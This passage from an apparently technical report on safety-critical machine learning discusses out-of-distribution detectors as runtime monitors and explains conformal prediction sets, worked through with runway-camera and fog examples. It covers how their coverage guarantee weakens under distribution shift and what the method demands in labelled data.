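Hodge and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They warn against equating in-distribution with safe and out-of-distribution (OOD) with unsafe, and note that even a detector that is right 99% of the time could miss enough failures to cause serious hazards. They still call OOD detection a "vital component" of the monitoring around an autonomous system. A safety case covers only the conditions its engineers assumed, so the monitoring must be able to detect when the system has left those conditions, even if the system might still work well.

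They recommend setting measurable targets for a detector, such as a maximum rate of false alarms at a given detection rate. They also recommend combining the detector with monitors of the sensors, the model and its outputs. They consider approximate methods such as ensembles insufficient for most safety-critical uses at run time, but acceptable for testing and for systems with low integrity requirements. That limits how much a designer can rely on Ovadia and colleagues' best method.

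For networks with advanced training, Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors that use distances or feature statistics, because their performance depends less on how the network was trained. Li and colleagues concede that extensive pretraining on many categories generally improves detection.

These replies are good reasons to use a detector as one alarm among several. They are weaker support for estimating an error rate from a distance score, which failed in the radar example even though the detector registered the change. Engineers could avoid part of the problem by measuring the cause of the change directly. For example, a visibility sensor can measure how thick the fog is, and the system can then look up the error rate that testers measured in fog of that thickness. The distance score would be a backup for conditions that nobody had listed, where a high score would be a reason for caution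 but not a measurement of the error rate.

### Prediction sets and their guarantee

In conformal prediction, the system instead reports a set of answers that is likely to include the right one. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives an example with pictures of a fox squirrel, in which the sets should include the right label 99% of the time.

To build such sets with 90% coverage, engineers take labelled pictures that the network wasn't trained on, for example 99 of them. They give each a score of 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the right answer, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The 90th score becomes the threshold. If it is 0.85, the set for a new picture includes every answer with a probability of at least 15%. A clear picture with probabilities of 95% for "runway", 4% for "taxiway" and 1% for "road" gets the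 set {runway}. A hazy one with 55%, 35% and 10% for the same answers gets {runway, taxiway}.

If the new picture comes from the same population as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is among the lowest 90 is therefore at least 90%, and in that case the set includes the right answer:

P(right answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α,

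where α is the accepted chance of a miss, here 10%. This holds for any network, however badly calibrated. A poor network simply produces larger sets.

The guarantee fails under shift because the new picture is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Suppose 10% of the labelled pictures show fog, and the sets contain the right answer for 92% of clear pictures and 72% of foggy ones. The average is 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 72%, which equals the guaranteed 90%. On a route where half the pictures are foggy, coverage drops to 82%. Even without any shift, the 90% is an average over all pictures, so a crew in fog gets only 72%.

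Weighted conformal prediction can restore the average rate at which the sets contain the right answer. Engineers apply importance weighting to the labelled pictures and choose the threshold from the weighted scores, which makes the sets larger. They might then contain the right answer for 97% of clear pictures and 83% of foggy ones, which averages 90% on the new route. The guarantee again holds only if the shift is a covariate shift and the weights are correct.

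The new picture also counts towards the total weight. If its kind is 100 times as common on the new route as among the 99 labelled pictures, it carries about half the total weight. The set then has to include every possible answer, which is no help to the crew but doesn't mislead them. The guarantee does not hold for conditions that never appear in the labelled pictures.

Engineers could instead set a separate threshold for each condition. If coverage is 90% in clear air and 90% in fog, it is 90% for any mix of the two, so they no longer need to know how common fog will be. But they need enough labelled pictures from each condition and a reliable way to tell which condition applies once the model is deployed.

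Conformal prediction needs a lot of labelled data to reach very high coverage. To keep the chance of missing the right answer at α, engineers need at least 1/α − 1 labelled pictures before the method can exclude any answer. For a camera taking ten pictures a second, meeting the least strict aviation failure rate would require about 36 million pictures. Conformal prediction is therefore more useful for deciding when to slow down or ask for help than for proving that a camera meets an aviation failure rate.

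The National Academies point out that engineers have to calibrate uncertainty for the conditions a system meets after deployment, and that some systems can do this as they run. A self-driving car that predicts where pedestrians and other cars will go can check within seconds whether it was right. If 10 of its last 100 independent predictions were wrong, its current error rate is probably between about 5% and 18%, and the car can adjust its confidence without assessing the weather. This doesn't work for a pedestrian the cameras never detected, because the car has no prediction to check.
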